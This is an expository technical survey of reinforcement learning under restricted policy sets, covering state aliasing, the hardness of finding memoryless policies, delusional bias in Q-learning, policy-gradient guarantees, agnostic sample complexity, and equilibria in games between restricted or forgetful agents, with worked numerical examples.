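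Russell and Subramanian instead leave the environment unchanged and limit the agent. A machine M can run a certain set of programs, and each program determines how the agent responds to what it has perceived so far. They use Feasible(M) to mean the set of ways of responding that at least one of these programs can produce in time. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of any program M can run.

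Feasible(M) plays the same role as a restricted policy set but covers more kinds of limitation. The program can have memory and may respond to an observation several steps late, and a restricted set of stationary policies cannot represent either. The restriction will usually be coupled, since a short program must use the same instructions in many situations.

Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. That is about 67 million bits, so the memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian find the best programs for simpler tasks, but not for chess.

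One of these tasks is sorting mail before the next letter arrives. The machine has several decision rules, each with a running time and an expected quality. Suppose one rule takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, while another takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. Without a deadline, the slower rule is better. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the faster rule has a 50% chance of finishing in time and scores 0.25 on average. The slower rule has a 30% chance and scores 0.21, so the machine should run the faster one.

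## What "best" means in a restricted set and how hard it is to find

An unrestricted agent can look for a policy that is best from every state. An agent under a statewise restriction can too, because it can combine the best parts of two permitted policies state by state. A coupled restriction can rule out the combined policy, and "best" then has no clear meaning until we decide how much each state counts.

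### No policy that is best from every state

Singh and colleagues show this with four states called 1, 2a, 2b and 3. From state 1 the agent moves to 2a or 2b with equal probability, then to 3, and then back to 1. It has a choice only in 2a and 2b, which look alike. Action A earns 100 in 2a and −100 in 2b, and action B does the reverse. All other moves earn nothing.

Let p be the probability of choosing A. The value of 2a is 100(2p − 1) and the value of 2b is −100(2p − 1), while states 1 and 3 have value zero whatever the agent does. "Always A" is best from 2a and "always B" is best from 2b. Combining them would earn 100 every round, but the agent can't tell 2a from 2b.

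Maximizing the value of each observation instead of each state doesn't help. Singh and colleagues define an observation's value as the average value of the states behind it, weighted by how often the agent is in each. In their second example, the agent chooses only in state 1. Action A gives a reward of 100 and leads to 2a, where the next move gives −100. Action B gives −100 and leads to 2b, where the next move gives 100. With a discount of 0.9, "always A" gives state 1 a value of about 37 and the observation shared by 2a and 2b a value of about −70. "Always B" reverses both signs. "Always A" is best from every state, so the two observations' values conflict only because the policy changes the weights.

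In the fully aliased corridor, the best probability of going right also depends on where the agent starts:

| Starting state | Best probability of right | Expected steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.59 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | 0.61 | 8.9 |

The policy that is best from state 1 takes 5.1 steps from state 3, where "always right" takes only one. But "always right" never reaches the goal from state 1 or 2.

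### Starting distributions and average reward

One remedy is to fix a starting distribution and maximize the average value over it. This assumes we know where the agent will start, and the best policy can be very sensitive to the distribution chosen. Suppose the agent in the first four-state example starts in 2a with probability w and otherwise in 2b. Its average value is 100(2p − 1)(2w − 1), so the best policy switches from "always B" to "always A" as w passes one half. Singh and colleagues also object that this criterion gives the start too much weight in a task that never ends.

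They prefer the average reward per step over an unlimited time. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under every stationary policy, so that this average doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Jaakkola and colleagues likewise assume that every state is reachable.

Average reward also turns out to be a way of weighting the observations. If we weight the discounted value of each observation by how often the agent receives it in the long run, the total is

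(average reward per step) / (1 − γ)

The long-run distribution over states stays the same after each step, so the weighted total v satisfies v = (average reward) + γv. Solving for v gives (average reward)/(1 − γ), so the discount γ does not affect which policy is best.

However, average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only for a limited time, and it can leave policies tied, as in the first four-state example, where every policy averages zero. The starting distribution can also still affect which policy is best, through the way a task restarts. If the corridor's goal gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to state 1, the average reward is one divided by the expected number of steps from state 1 to the goal, so the best probability of going right is again 0.59.

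Singh and colleagues admit that their definition of an optimal policy is somewhat arbitrary, since the only reason to limit the search to stationary policies is to save computation. Dietterich's recursive optimality is a similar compromise, a weaker criterion that is easier to satisfy.

### Why improving each state separately fails

Policy iteration, a standard method for unrestricted agents, computes the value of the current policy. In each state, it then switches to the action with the highest value if the agent follows the current policy afterwards. A coupled restriction may rule out the resulting policy.

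The fully aliased corridor shows what goes wrong. The table describes the best permitted policy from state 1, which goes right with probability 0.59.

| State | Advantage of right over left, in steps | Expected visits | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 2 | −6.5 | 4.1 | −26.9 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 17.0 |

Policy iteration would switch to right, left, right in the three states. The agent can't follow this policy because it can only raise or lower one probability for all three. The effect of a small change in that probability is proportional to the sum of the products, which is zero, so no small change helps.

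Jaakkola and colleagues' method uses averages of this kind to move the policy a little towards the better actions. They prove that the predicted gain is correct up to an error proportional to the square of the step size.

Changes to the policy must be small because the averages change with it. When the probability of going right is 0.5, the products in the corridor sum to 8, which favours going right. Raising the probability to 0.51 saves 0.075 steps, close to the predicted 0.08, but if it is raised to 1, the agent never arrives.

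### The geometry of state-action frequencies

Müller and Montúfar describe the same difficulty geometrically. Instead of action probabilities, they use state-action frequencies, which measure how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, discounted over time:

η(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is Σ r(s, a) η(s, a), which is linear in the frequencies η(s, a). Dividing η(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in s.

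If the agent sees the state, the possible frequencies are all the non-negative numbers that satisfy one linear equation per state:

Σₐ η(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) η(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all pairs s′ and a′. The equation requires the agent to be in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. Together these conditions define a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. Finding the best policy is then a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

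The corridor has no discounting, so we can count expected visits instead. Let R₁ and L₁ be the expected numbers of right and left moves in state 1, and so on. For an agent that reaches the goal, the linear equations reduce to R₁ = 1 + R₂, L₂ = 1 + L₃ and R₃ = 1. The expected number of steps is therefore

3 + L₁ + 2R₂ + 2L₃

A wrong move in state 1 wastes one step, and a wrong move in state 2 or 3 wastes two. An agent that sees the state can avoid wrong moves in all three states and finish in three steps.

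If the three states look alike, the ratio of right to left moves must be the same in each. This adds two equations:

R₁L₂ = L₁R₂ and R₁L₃ = L₁R₃

Since R₁ and L₂ are at least 1, the first equation means that neither L₁ nor R₂ can be zero. The equations multiply unknowns together, so the problem is no longer a linear program. The possible counts form a curve, and the average of two points on it may not be on the curve. For example, averaging the counts for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 gives the counts of an agent that goes right with probabilities of about 0.63, 0.64 and 0.60 in the three states. The aliased agent can't do this because it must use the same probability in all three.

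Müller and Montúfar show that a linear condition on the action probabilities in k states becomes a polynomial condition of degree k on the frequencies. A condition on a single state therefore has degree one. For example, a minimum probability of 0.05 for every action requires η(s, a) to be at least 0.05 times the total frequency of s, so the problem remains a linear program. Under noiseless aliasing, each condition compares two states and is quadratic. With a noisy sensor, one condition can involve many states and so have a higher degree.

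Curved constraints can create several peaks in the reward. When the agent sees the state, every policy is connected to an optimal one by a path along which the reward never falls. Under aliasing, the reward may have to fall before it can reach the optimum. For an agent with two actions and only one observation, Müller and Montúfar prove that the reward typically has at most |S| critical points (points where the slope is zero, including peaks and valleys) strictly between the two deterministic policies. DeWeese and Qu's two-state process, for example, has one critical point in the middle, where the cost is highest, and a local optimum at each end.

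Müller and Montúfar also used the quadratic constraints to solve mazes of up to 199 states, in which the agent sees only the eight neighbouring cells. With a discount of 0.9999, their method reached about the same reward as two alternatives in less time. One alternative, which uses the Bellman equations as constraints, failed to converge in about 15% of the problems with discounts at least this high. But the solver only searches for a local optimum, so similar rewards don't prove that any method found the best policy.

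### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

Finding the best memoryless policy is hard even if the agent knows exactly how the environment works. Littman showed in 1994 that deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy reaches a given performance is NP-complete (reported in Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011, *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*). Computer scientists therefore expect no algorithm to solve this problem quickly in every case.

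Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is still hard when the agent can randomize. They consider an agent that gets the same observation at every step, so it must always use the same action probabilities. The proof starts with the problem of finding the largest set of nodes with no direct connections between them, in a network where every node has three neighbours. This problem is known to be hard, and the proof turns it into a decision process.

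The decision process has one state and one action for each node, and choosing a node moves the agent there. The agent receives a penalty if it chooses the node it is already at or one of that node's neighbours. Apart from a constant, its expected penalty is the probability that two independent choices are the same node or neighbours. Motzkin and Straus proved that the lowest possible value of this probability is 1/k, where k is the size of the largest set of nodes in which no two are neighbours. An algorithm that finds the best policy would therefore also find k.

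For example, take six nodes in two groups of three, with every node connected to all three nodes in the other group. An agent that chooses evenly among all six is penalized with probability 2/3. If it chooses evenly among the three nodes of one group, that probability drops to 1/3, the minimum. Either group achieves this minimum, but mixing the two makes a penalty more likely.

If the agent must be deterministic and has only one observation, we can easily find the best policy by testing each action. Allowing the agent to randomize can give much better policies but makes the search hard. The best probabilities can contain square roots, like the corridor's 2 − √2. Vlassis and colleagues prove that this search is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given integer, a question whose exact difficulty was unknown.

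They also identify an easy special case. If every action is as likely to move the agent from s to s′ as from s′ to s, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there, some deterministic policy is best.

### Q-learning depends on how the agent explores

Q-learning usually has the advantage that an agent can learn the best policy while following a different one. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its way of exploring doesn't affect the final values. Aliasing removes this advantage, because the final values then depend on how often exploration puts the agent in each of the states that look alike. For a fixed exploration policy that tries every action, Singh and colleagues give these values as

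Q(X, a) = Σₛ w(s | X, a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(X′, a′) ]

where X and X′ are observations and w(s | X, a) is the long-run probability that the agent is in state s when it observes X and takes action a.

Their two-state problem shows how misleading these values can be. Action A leads to state a, and action B leads to state b. Changing state earns a reward of 1, and staying earns −1. If the agent explores by choosing B with probability q, it is in state b with probability q. The average immediate reward is 2q − 1 for A and 1 − 2q for B. Q-learning therefore gives a higher value to whichever action the agent tried less often.

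With q = 0.7 and a discount of 0.9, the learned values are 4 for A and 3.2 for B. But an agent that then always chooses A gets a return of −8 at best. If it learns again while choosing A most of the time, Q-learning will give B the higher value. Neither set of values indicates that the even split does much better.

### Delusional bias

Q-learning can also fail when the agent can tell every state apart but its Q-function can't express every combination of actions. An update for one state uses the estimate for the highest-valued action in the next state and assumes that the agent will take that action there. Lu and colleagues call it delusional bias when updates rely on a set of actions that no single expressible policy would take.

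In their four-state example, repeating the second action leads to a reward of 2, while the first action earns at most 0.3 and usually ends the episode. The Q-function has two weights:

| State | Estimate for first action | Estimate for second action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

Working backwards from state 4, ordinary updates carry the reward of 2 to state 3, then to state 2 and finally to state 1. Every update looks correct on its own. But writing down the conditions on the weights reveals a contradiction:

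| Choices | Required weights | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second action in every state | θ₁ both positive and negative | 2, but impossible |
| First action in state 1, second in state 4 | θ₂ between 0.8θ₁ and −θ₁ | 0.5 |
| First action in states 1 and 4 | θ₂ above both 0.8θ₁ and −θ₁ | 0.3 |

The weights (−2, 0.5) produce the best expressible policy, but Q-learning doesn't stay at them. With these weights, the second action has an estimate of 2 in state 3, so the update for state 2 moves that state's estimate from −1.6 towards 2 by raising θ₁. This lowers the estimates for the second action in states 3 and 4. If the agent takes a random action half the time, the weights settle near (−0.235, 0.279). The greedy policy then takes the first action in state 4 and is worth only 0.3. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the policy worth 0.5 if it skips the contradictory updates.

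More data or computation doesn't remove the problem, which can even make a shorter planning horizon work better. Lu and colleagues give an example in which training with a discount of 0 produces a better policy than training with a discount of 1, even though they judge both policies by undiscounted reward. With a discount of 0, the updates ignore future values, so they can't rely on contradictory future actions.

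Their remedy is to store several values for each state and action, each with the set of weights for which it is valid. When the algorithm combines values, it discards any combination whose sets have no weights in common. They prove that this finds the best expressible policy if the algorithm can store values for every state separately.

The number of such sets can be large. The bound on the running time grows roughly as the number of states to the power 2d, where d is the VC dimension of the greedy policies. For a linear Q-function with a fixed number of features, the bound is polynomial in the number of states. But for a memoryless agent with two actions, d is the number of observations, so the bound is exponential in that number. This is consistent with Littman's hardness result.

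Su and colleagues apply the same idea of consistency to deep Q-learning, where the actions assumed in the training targets should all belong to one greedy policy. Policy gradient methods sometimes avoid the issue because they evaluate policies the agent can follow. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a problem where the features suit only part of the environment. Its policy gradient method provably earns a reward within any chosen margin of 1/2 there, but according to the paper, there is no reason to expect a similar guarantee for Q-learning.

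### When policy gradients find the best policy

Optimizing the actual performance of permitted policies avoids contradictory assumptions, but the agent can still get stuck at a local optimum. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives conditions that prevent this. A policy class is closed under policy improvement if it contains, for each of its policies, the policy that policy iteration would choose next. If the class has this property and the starting states cover the state space well enough, any policy where the slope of performance gives no direction of improvement is globally optimal.

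An agent can fail to find the optimal policy even when its class contains it. DeWeese and Qu's agent, which must go right with the same probability in both states, can represent the optimal policy "always right" but gets stuck at "always left". Under "always left", the expected cost is 5 from the left state and 6 from the right. Going right once from the left state would raise the cost to 6.8, but going right once from the right state would lower it to 4.8. Policy iteration therefore switches to staying put in both states.

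Under this new policy, the agent incurs no penalty from the right state, so the next improvement is to go right in both states. An unrestricted agent thus reaches the optimum in two improvements, but the restricted agent can't follow the intermediate policy.

Bhandari and Russo also bound the loss when a class is only approximately closed. But a closed class must contain an optimal policy, so this doesn't directly cover agents for which every permitted policy is worse than the optimum. Sherman and colleagues use a weaker condition that can hold for such agents. If J is the expected cost and J⋆ is the lowest cost in the class, every policy π in the class must satisfy

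J(π) − J⋆ ≤ ν G(π) + ε

where G(π) is the largest saving that the slope at π predicts for a move to another policy in the class. In other words, a policy can be far from the best only if the slope reveals a worthwhile improvement, apart from an error of ε.

In DeWeese and Qu's example, the slope at "always left" predicts no reduction in cost, although this policy has a cost of 5.4 and the best has a cost of 1.2. The condition then holds only if ε is at least 4.2, so no guarantee based on it can rule out the agent staying at "always left".

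Under this condition, Sherman and colleagues improve the guarantee for conservative policy iteration, an older method that mixes a little of an improved policy into the current one at each update. Ignoring estimation errors and ε, the bound on the remaining loss after K updates is proportional to 1/K, compared with 1/√K in earlier work. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 100 times as many updates, rather than 10,000 times as many.

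However, the method has to store every policy it has mixed in, which is impractical for large neural networks. A new version fits a single policy to each mixture and stores at most two. Its bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to K^(−2/3), and requires the class to be convex.

Sherman and colleagues estimated ν while training neural networks on two simple control tasks and two small video games, with ten runs of each. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. For a closed class, the theory guarantees only that ν is at most D/(1 − γ), where D measures how poorly the starting states cover the states an optimal policy visits. This bound is 1,000 when D = 10 and γ = 0.99.

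The low estimates are encouraging, but they don't show that training found the best policy. Sherman and colleagues treated the lowest cost in each run as the best achievable, so a much better policy elsewhere in the class wouldn't affect the estimate. They report that local optima played a role in the two games.

### How many samples an agent needs

Agnostic reinforcement learning is the study of how much experience an agent needs to come close to the best policy in its class, even if the class omits the optimal policy. In binary classification, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* investigates whether reinforcement learning has a similar theory.

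How hard it is to find the best policy in a restricted set depends on how the agent can collect data. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, list three basic approaches that work without any special structure. The agent can test every policy separately, learn about every observation separately, or act at random and reweight the results to estimate each policy's value. For tasks with H steps and A actions, the last approach needs on the order of Aᴴ samples, which is about a million for two actions and 20 steps.

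Coverability is one measure of how hard exploration is. It is low if some fixed distribution of data covers all the states that policies in the class tend to visit. The spanning capacity of a class is its highest coverability in any environment. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* reports that spanning capacity determines how many samples the agent needs in the worst case if it can return to any state it has already seen. In ordinary learning, where the agent must start over each episode, low spanning capacity isn't enough to guarantee efficient learning. Spanning capacity is also pessimistic, since it is exponentially large even for linear policies.

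Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that low coverability in the actual environment isn't enough either. Their example works like a combination lock. At each of H steps, one of two actions is correct, and a single mistake makes the final reward zero. The agent almost never sees the same observation twice, so it can't tell whether it has already made a mistake.

Even if the agent can request the outcome of any action after any observation, it needs a number of samples exponential in H. Far more observations are possible after a mistake than before one, so random requests almost always start from a state where the agent has already failed. The policy class is closed under improvement and contains the optimal policy, so the obstacle is exploration rather than a poor policy class.

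Suppose instead that the agent can start episodes from a distribution that covers all the important states. If the class is closed under improvement, policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP) needs only a polynomial number of samples. It chooses the policy for the last step first and works backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that without closure, agnostic learning can again require exponentially many samples.

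The proof adds decoy states that the agent can never reach from the real start. A quarter of the new starting points are on the correct path, a quarter are decoys and half are states after a mistake. The correct sequence earns 1 from the correct path and 0 from a decoy, while any sequence earns 1 half the time after a mistake. The correct sequence therefore succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Every other sequence also succeeds half the time, so the agent can't tell from these rewards which sequence is correct.

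PSDP can fail even when the class contains the optimal policy. In a two-step example, it chooses the last action by its average performance over the extra starting points, and that action is wrong for the real task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether another method could always succeed when the class contains the optimal policy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm finds a near-best policy in the class when the agent has both kinds of access, so that it can start from a suitable covering distribution and return to any observation it has already seen. The environment must also be a Block MDP, in which a small number of hidden states produce many different observations, but each observation can come from only one hidden state. The algorithm builds a small model that predicts the value of every policy in the class to within a chosen error, then picks the policy with the highest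 predicted value. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, actions and steps, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

The policy class can omit the optimal policy, and the algorithm needs no separate class of value functions. But it doesn't cover the aliased corridor, where several states can produce the same observation.

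## Games between restricted agents

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Restricting one agent's policies can therefore change how all of them should act. It can also leave them without any stable combination of policies.

### Stochastic games and equilibrium

A stochastic game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. In each state, the agents choose actions at the same time, and their joint action determines each agent's own reward and the probability of each possible next state. A stochastic game with only one agent is an ordinary Markov decision process, and one with only one state is a matrix game, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors.

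If the other agents keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision process, and a best response is a policy with the highest value in that process. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss costs 1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. John Nash proved in 1950 that every matrix game has an equilibrium, and Fink extended the result to discounted stochastic games in 1964.

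Both proofs assume that every agent has its full policy set. For agents with restricted policy sets, Bowling and Veloso define a restricted equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best in its own set, given the policies of the others. Economists use a similar concept, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a best response within a restricted class. For example, the class may contain only policies that depend on prices and ignore the full distribution behind them.

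The existence of an equilibrium matters for learning. Some algorithms compute equilibria directly, so they need one to exist. Others, such as Q-learning, look for a best response to the other agents' behavior. If several such learners all converge to fixed policies, each policy is a best response to the rest, so the policies form an equilibrium. These learners therefore can't all converge in a game that has no equilibrium.

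### Two versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors

If both players must use deterministic policies, then in each of the nine combinations at least one player would do better by switching, so no restricted equilibrium exists. Bowling and Veloso point out that Q-learning has this limitation because it learns deterministic policies, so there are many games in which two Q-learners can't converge.

Now suppose that only one player is limited and must play Paper exactly half the time. This player can still divide the other half freely between Rock and Scissors, which amounts to mixing two actions: s₁, an even mix of Rock and Paper, and s₂, an even mix of Paper and Scissors. The free player's average rewards are:

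| Free player | Against s₁ | Against s₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | −1/2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1/2 |

In equilibrium the free player never plays Rock, and plays Paper with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 2/3. This strategy earns 1/6 on average against either s₁ or s₂. The limited player uses s₁ two-thirds of the time, so its overall probabilities are 1/3 for Rock, 1/2 for Paper and 1/6 for Scissors.

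The equilibrium is stable only because the limited player can't deviate freely. If it could play Rock every time, it would earn 1/3 on average instead of losing 1/6. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures separately how much a player could gain by switching to another policy in its class and how much it could gain by switching to any policy. Here the first gain is zero and the second is 1/2. The paper shows that the two gains are nearly equal if the class always contains a policy that does nearly as well as the best unrestricted response.

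The difference can be large even when the class contains every policy that depends only on the current state. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) studies coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random draw can coordinate the players' policies. In one of its H-step games, no player gains by switching to a policy based on the current state, but some player can gain at least H/4 by switching to a policy that uses the past.

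### A game with convex policy sets and no equilibrium

The deterministic policies in Rock-Paper-Scissors don't form a convex set, while the limited player's policies in the second version do. Bowling and Veloso prove that convex policy sets guarantee an equilibrium in games with one state, but their three-state example shows that convexity isn't enough in general.

In this zero-sum game, the row player chooses U or D and the column player chooses L or R. In the starting state, only the column player's action matters. L usually leads to state s_L and R to state s_R, but with a small probability ε the game goes to the other state. The row player earns 1 in s_L if the players choose D and R, and 1 in s_R if they choose U and L. All other rewards are zero. After one round in s_L or s_R, the game returns to the starting state.

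Both players must use the same action probabilities in all three states, as if the states were fully aliased. Let u be the probability of U and l the probability of L. Adding up the cases gives the row player's expected reward per round:

(1 − 2ε) l(1 − l) + ε [ ul + (1 − u)(1 − l) ]

The term l(1 − l) is the probability that the column player picks two different actions in a row in a particular order, such as L then R. A column player that always chooses L usually arrives in s_L, where L is safe, but one that mixes often arrives there and then plays R. Mixing therefore hurts the column player whatever the row player does, so its best response is always deterministic.

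When ε = 0.1 and the row player chooses U half the time, the column player loses 0.05 per round if it always plays L or always plays R, but 0.25 if it mixes them evenly. The only best response is L if U is less likely than D, and R if U is more likely.

The players' best responses form a cycle. The row player answers L with U, the column player answers U with R, the row player answers R with D, and the column player answers D with L. Mixing can't break the cycle, because the column player never has a reason to mix and the row player has none against a deterministic opponent.

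Each player's policy set is a convex line segment, but the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists also require the set of best responses to be convex. The column player's best responses to an even mix of U and D are only the two ends of the segment, so this set is not convex and the proofs do not apply.

The two players also have different guarantees. With ε = 0.1, the row player can secure 0.05 per round by mixing evenly, and the column player can limit its loss to 0.1 per round by always playing L. These are the players' safest policies, but they don't form an equilibrium.

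This gap would close if the column player flipped a fair coin before the game to choose between "always L" and "always R". Every permitted policy would then earn the row player 0.05 per round. If the row player mixes evenly at each step, the column player can't get its loss below 0.05, so these two strategies form an equilibrium. However, the column player would have to remember the result of the coin flip, which a memoryless agent can't do.

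### When an equilibrium exists

Bowling and Veloso prove that a restricted equilibrium exists if every player's policy set is convex and its set of best responses to any permitted policies of the other players is also convex. The proof uses the function that maps each combination of policies to the set of all combinations of best responses to it. An equilibrium is a combination that is among its own best responses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the sets are convex and compact and limits of best responses are also best responses. This last condition holds because the values are continuous.

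They then identify games in which the sets of best responses are convex, and one case that doesn't require convexity. The table also lists the limitations from the earlier sections that each result covers.

| Game | Policy sets must be | State aliasing | Parameterized policies | Options and reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state | Convex | Doesn't arise | If the set is convex | Fixed options, chosen again at every step |
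| Any game with discounting | Statewise convex | No | If each parameter affects one state | Fixed options, chosen again at every step |
| No player affects the transitions | Convex | Yes | If the set is convex | Also reuse of a freely chosen rule |
| One player controls the transitions, with discounting | Statewise convex for the controller, convex for the others | For all except the controller | If the set meets the condition for that player | Reuse for all except the controller |
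| All players have the same rewards | Non-empty and compact | Yes | Yes, if the set contains its limits | Yes |

For statewise convex sets, the proof uses the fact that some permitted policy is best from every state. Any two such policies have the same value in every state. The Bellman equations are linear in the action probabilities, so any average of the two policies has the same values and is also a best response.

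If no player affects the transitions, a policy can't change how often the game visits each state. Its value is a weighted average of its rewards in each state, with fixed weights. An average of two best responses therefore earns the same as each of them, even if the policy set ties the choice in one state to the choice in another. Bowling and Veloso give the example of instruments on a space probe that follows a planned route. Each instrument decides what data to gather and can interfere with the others, but none affects the route.

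The result for a single controller combines these arguments. If one agent steers the probe and the others only gather data, the first argument applies to the agent that steers and the second to the others. In a competitive example, a railway company's slow investments determine the state of a market, while a trucking company can adapt almost immediately.

When all players have the same rewards, the proof that an equilibrium exists is much shorter. The sets of permitted policies are compact and the value is continuous, so some combination of permitted policies has the highest value, and no player can improve on it alone. This is the only result that covers all the limitations in earlier sections, including softmax policies with capped weights. It also extends to agents that commit to options if we treat the running option as part of the state.

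Such a game can also have bad equilibria. Suppose two agents share the three-state corridor, one choosing the moves in states 1 and 3 and the other choosing the move in state 2. Both receive a discounted reward of −1 per step. If the first agent always goes left in state 1 and the second always goes right in state 2, neither can get them to the goal by changing only its own policy, so this is an equilibrium. The policies that reach the goal in three steps are also an equilibrium.

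### Learning against a limited opponent

Bowling and Veloso tested whether learning agents find restricted equilibria. They used WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that adjusts its policy in small steps towards better actions and varies its learning rate to allow for the other agent's learning. The unrestricted learner received no information about its opponent's limitation.

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, both learners converged to playing each move with probability 1/3. When one learner had to play Paper half the time, they converged to the restricted equilibrium, and the unrestricted learner earned 1/6 per game.

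The other test in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria* was Colonel Blotto, in which one player divides four regiments between two battlefields and the other divides three. The player with more regiments on a battlefield earns one plus the number of regiments it defeats there, and the opponent loses the same amount. Without limitations, the player with four regiments earns 14/9 (about 1.56) in equilibrium, sending all four to a single battlefield 8/9 of the time and otherwise splitting them evenly.

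The experimenters then let the stronger player place only two of its four regiments, while the other two went to random battlefields. The learners again converged to the restricted equilibrium, and the stronger player's average reward fell to zero. In this equilibrium, its opponent puts all three regiments on one randomly chosen battlefield, and the stronger player can't concentrate its own forces reliably enough to exploit this.

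Learning was also faster with the limitation. The graphs for the limited Blotto game cover 300,000 trials, compared with 1.2 million for the unrestricted one. Bowling and Veloso expect a larger speed-up in games with many states, but both of their test games have only one. In these games, the limited player mixes a few fixed strategies. This kind of limitation can be modeled as an implicit game, so an equilibrium was certain to exist. The experiments therefore don't show how learners behave when a coupled restriction removes the equilibrium.

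A restriction can benefit the restricted player in some games, but not in zero-sum games or games where everyone has the same rewards. Suppose two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go to the same concert, the person who prefers it earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they go to different concerts, both earn nothing. In one equilibrium, both randomize and earn 2/3 on average. If the person who prefers Bach can only go to the Bach concert, the other's best response is to go there too, so the restricted person earns 2.

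### Imperfect recall

Game theorists studied agents that can't distinguish situations long before this work on reinforcement learning. They often draw a game as a tree and group the decision points that a player can't tell apart into information sets. A player has perfect recall if, within each information set, every point follows the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions. Otherwise the player has forgotten something and has imperfect recall. An agent with a memoryless policy typically has imperfect recall.

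The best-known example has a single player. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who must leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and passing both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second the driver can't remember passing the first.

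This is state aliasing with two states. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best deterministic policy is to continue every time, which is worth 1. The best randomized policy continues with probability 2/3 and is worth 4/3. A driver who could count the exits would get 4, but this requires taking different actions after the same observation, as in the aliased corridor.

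Piccione and Rubinstein call it absentmindedness when a player can reach the same information set twice in one run of the game. They prove, following Isbell (1957), that randomizing at each decision can benefit a single player only in such cases. The aliased corridor is such a case because the agent gets the same observation at every step.

They also found an apparent contradiction, in which the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan without having learned anything unexpected. Under that plan, the driver continues with probability 2/3 and so reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. On reaching an exit, the driver should therefore believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Given this belief, continuing with probability 1/3, not 2/3, appears to maximize the expected payoff from that point.

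The contradiction depends on assuming that if the driver changes his mind at one exit, he also changes what he does at the other. If he can change only the present choice and will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, continuing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the best plan is consistent when we treat the driver as several "selves" who decide separately. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but create no paradox.

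This is the same calculation as for the best policy in the aliased corridor. Continuing is better by 2 at the first exit and worse by 3 at the second, and the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. The weighted advantages cancel, so a small change in p doesn't help.

### A forgetful penalty taker

In games with more than one player, imperfect recall can rule out a Nash equilibrium. Wichardt (2008) showed this with a counterexample in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a variation as a penalty shoot-out in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper tries to guess the side.

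Let a and b be the shooter's probabilities of choosing left at the two decisions, and q the probability that the goalkeeper jumps left. If the goalkeeper saves every working shot on the side of the jump and none on the other, the probability of a goal is

ab(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − b)q

Against a goalkeeper who picks sides evenly, "left twice" and "right twice" each score half the time, but choosing at random each time scores only a quarter of the time. As in Bowling and Veloso's three-state game, the only best responses are two deterministic policies. The shooter scores most often by being predictable, but a goalkeeper facing a predictable shooter always jumps to the correct side, so no equilibrium exists.

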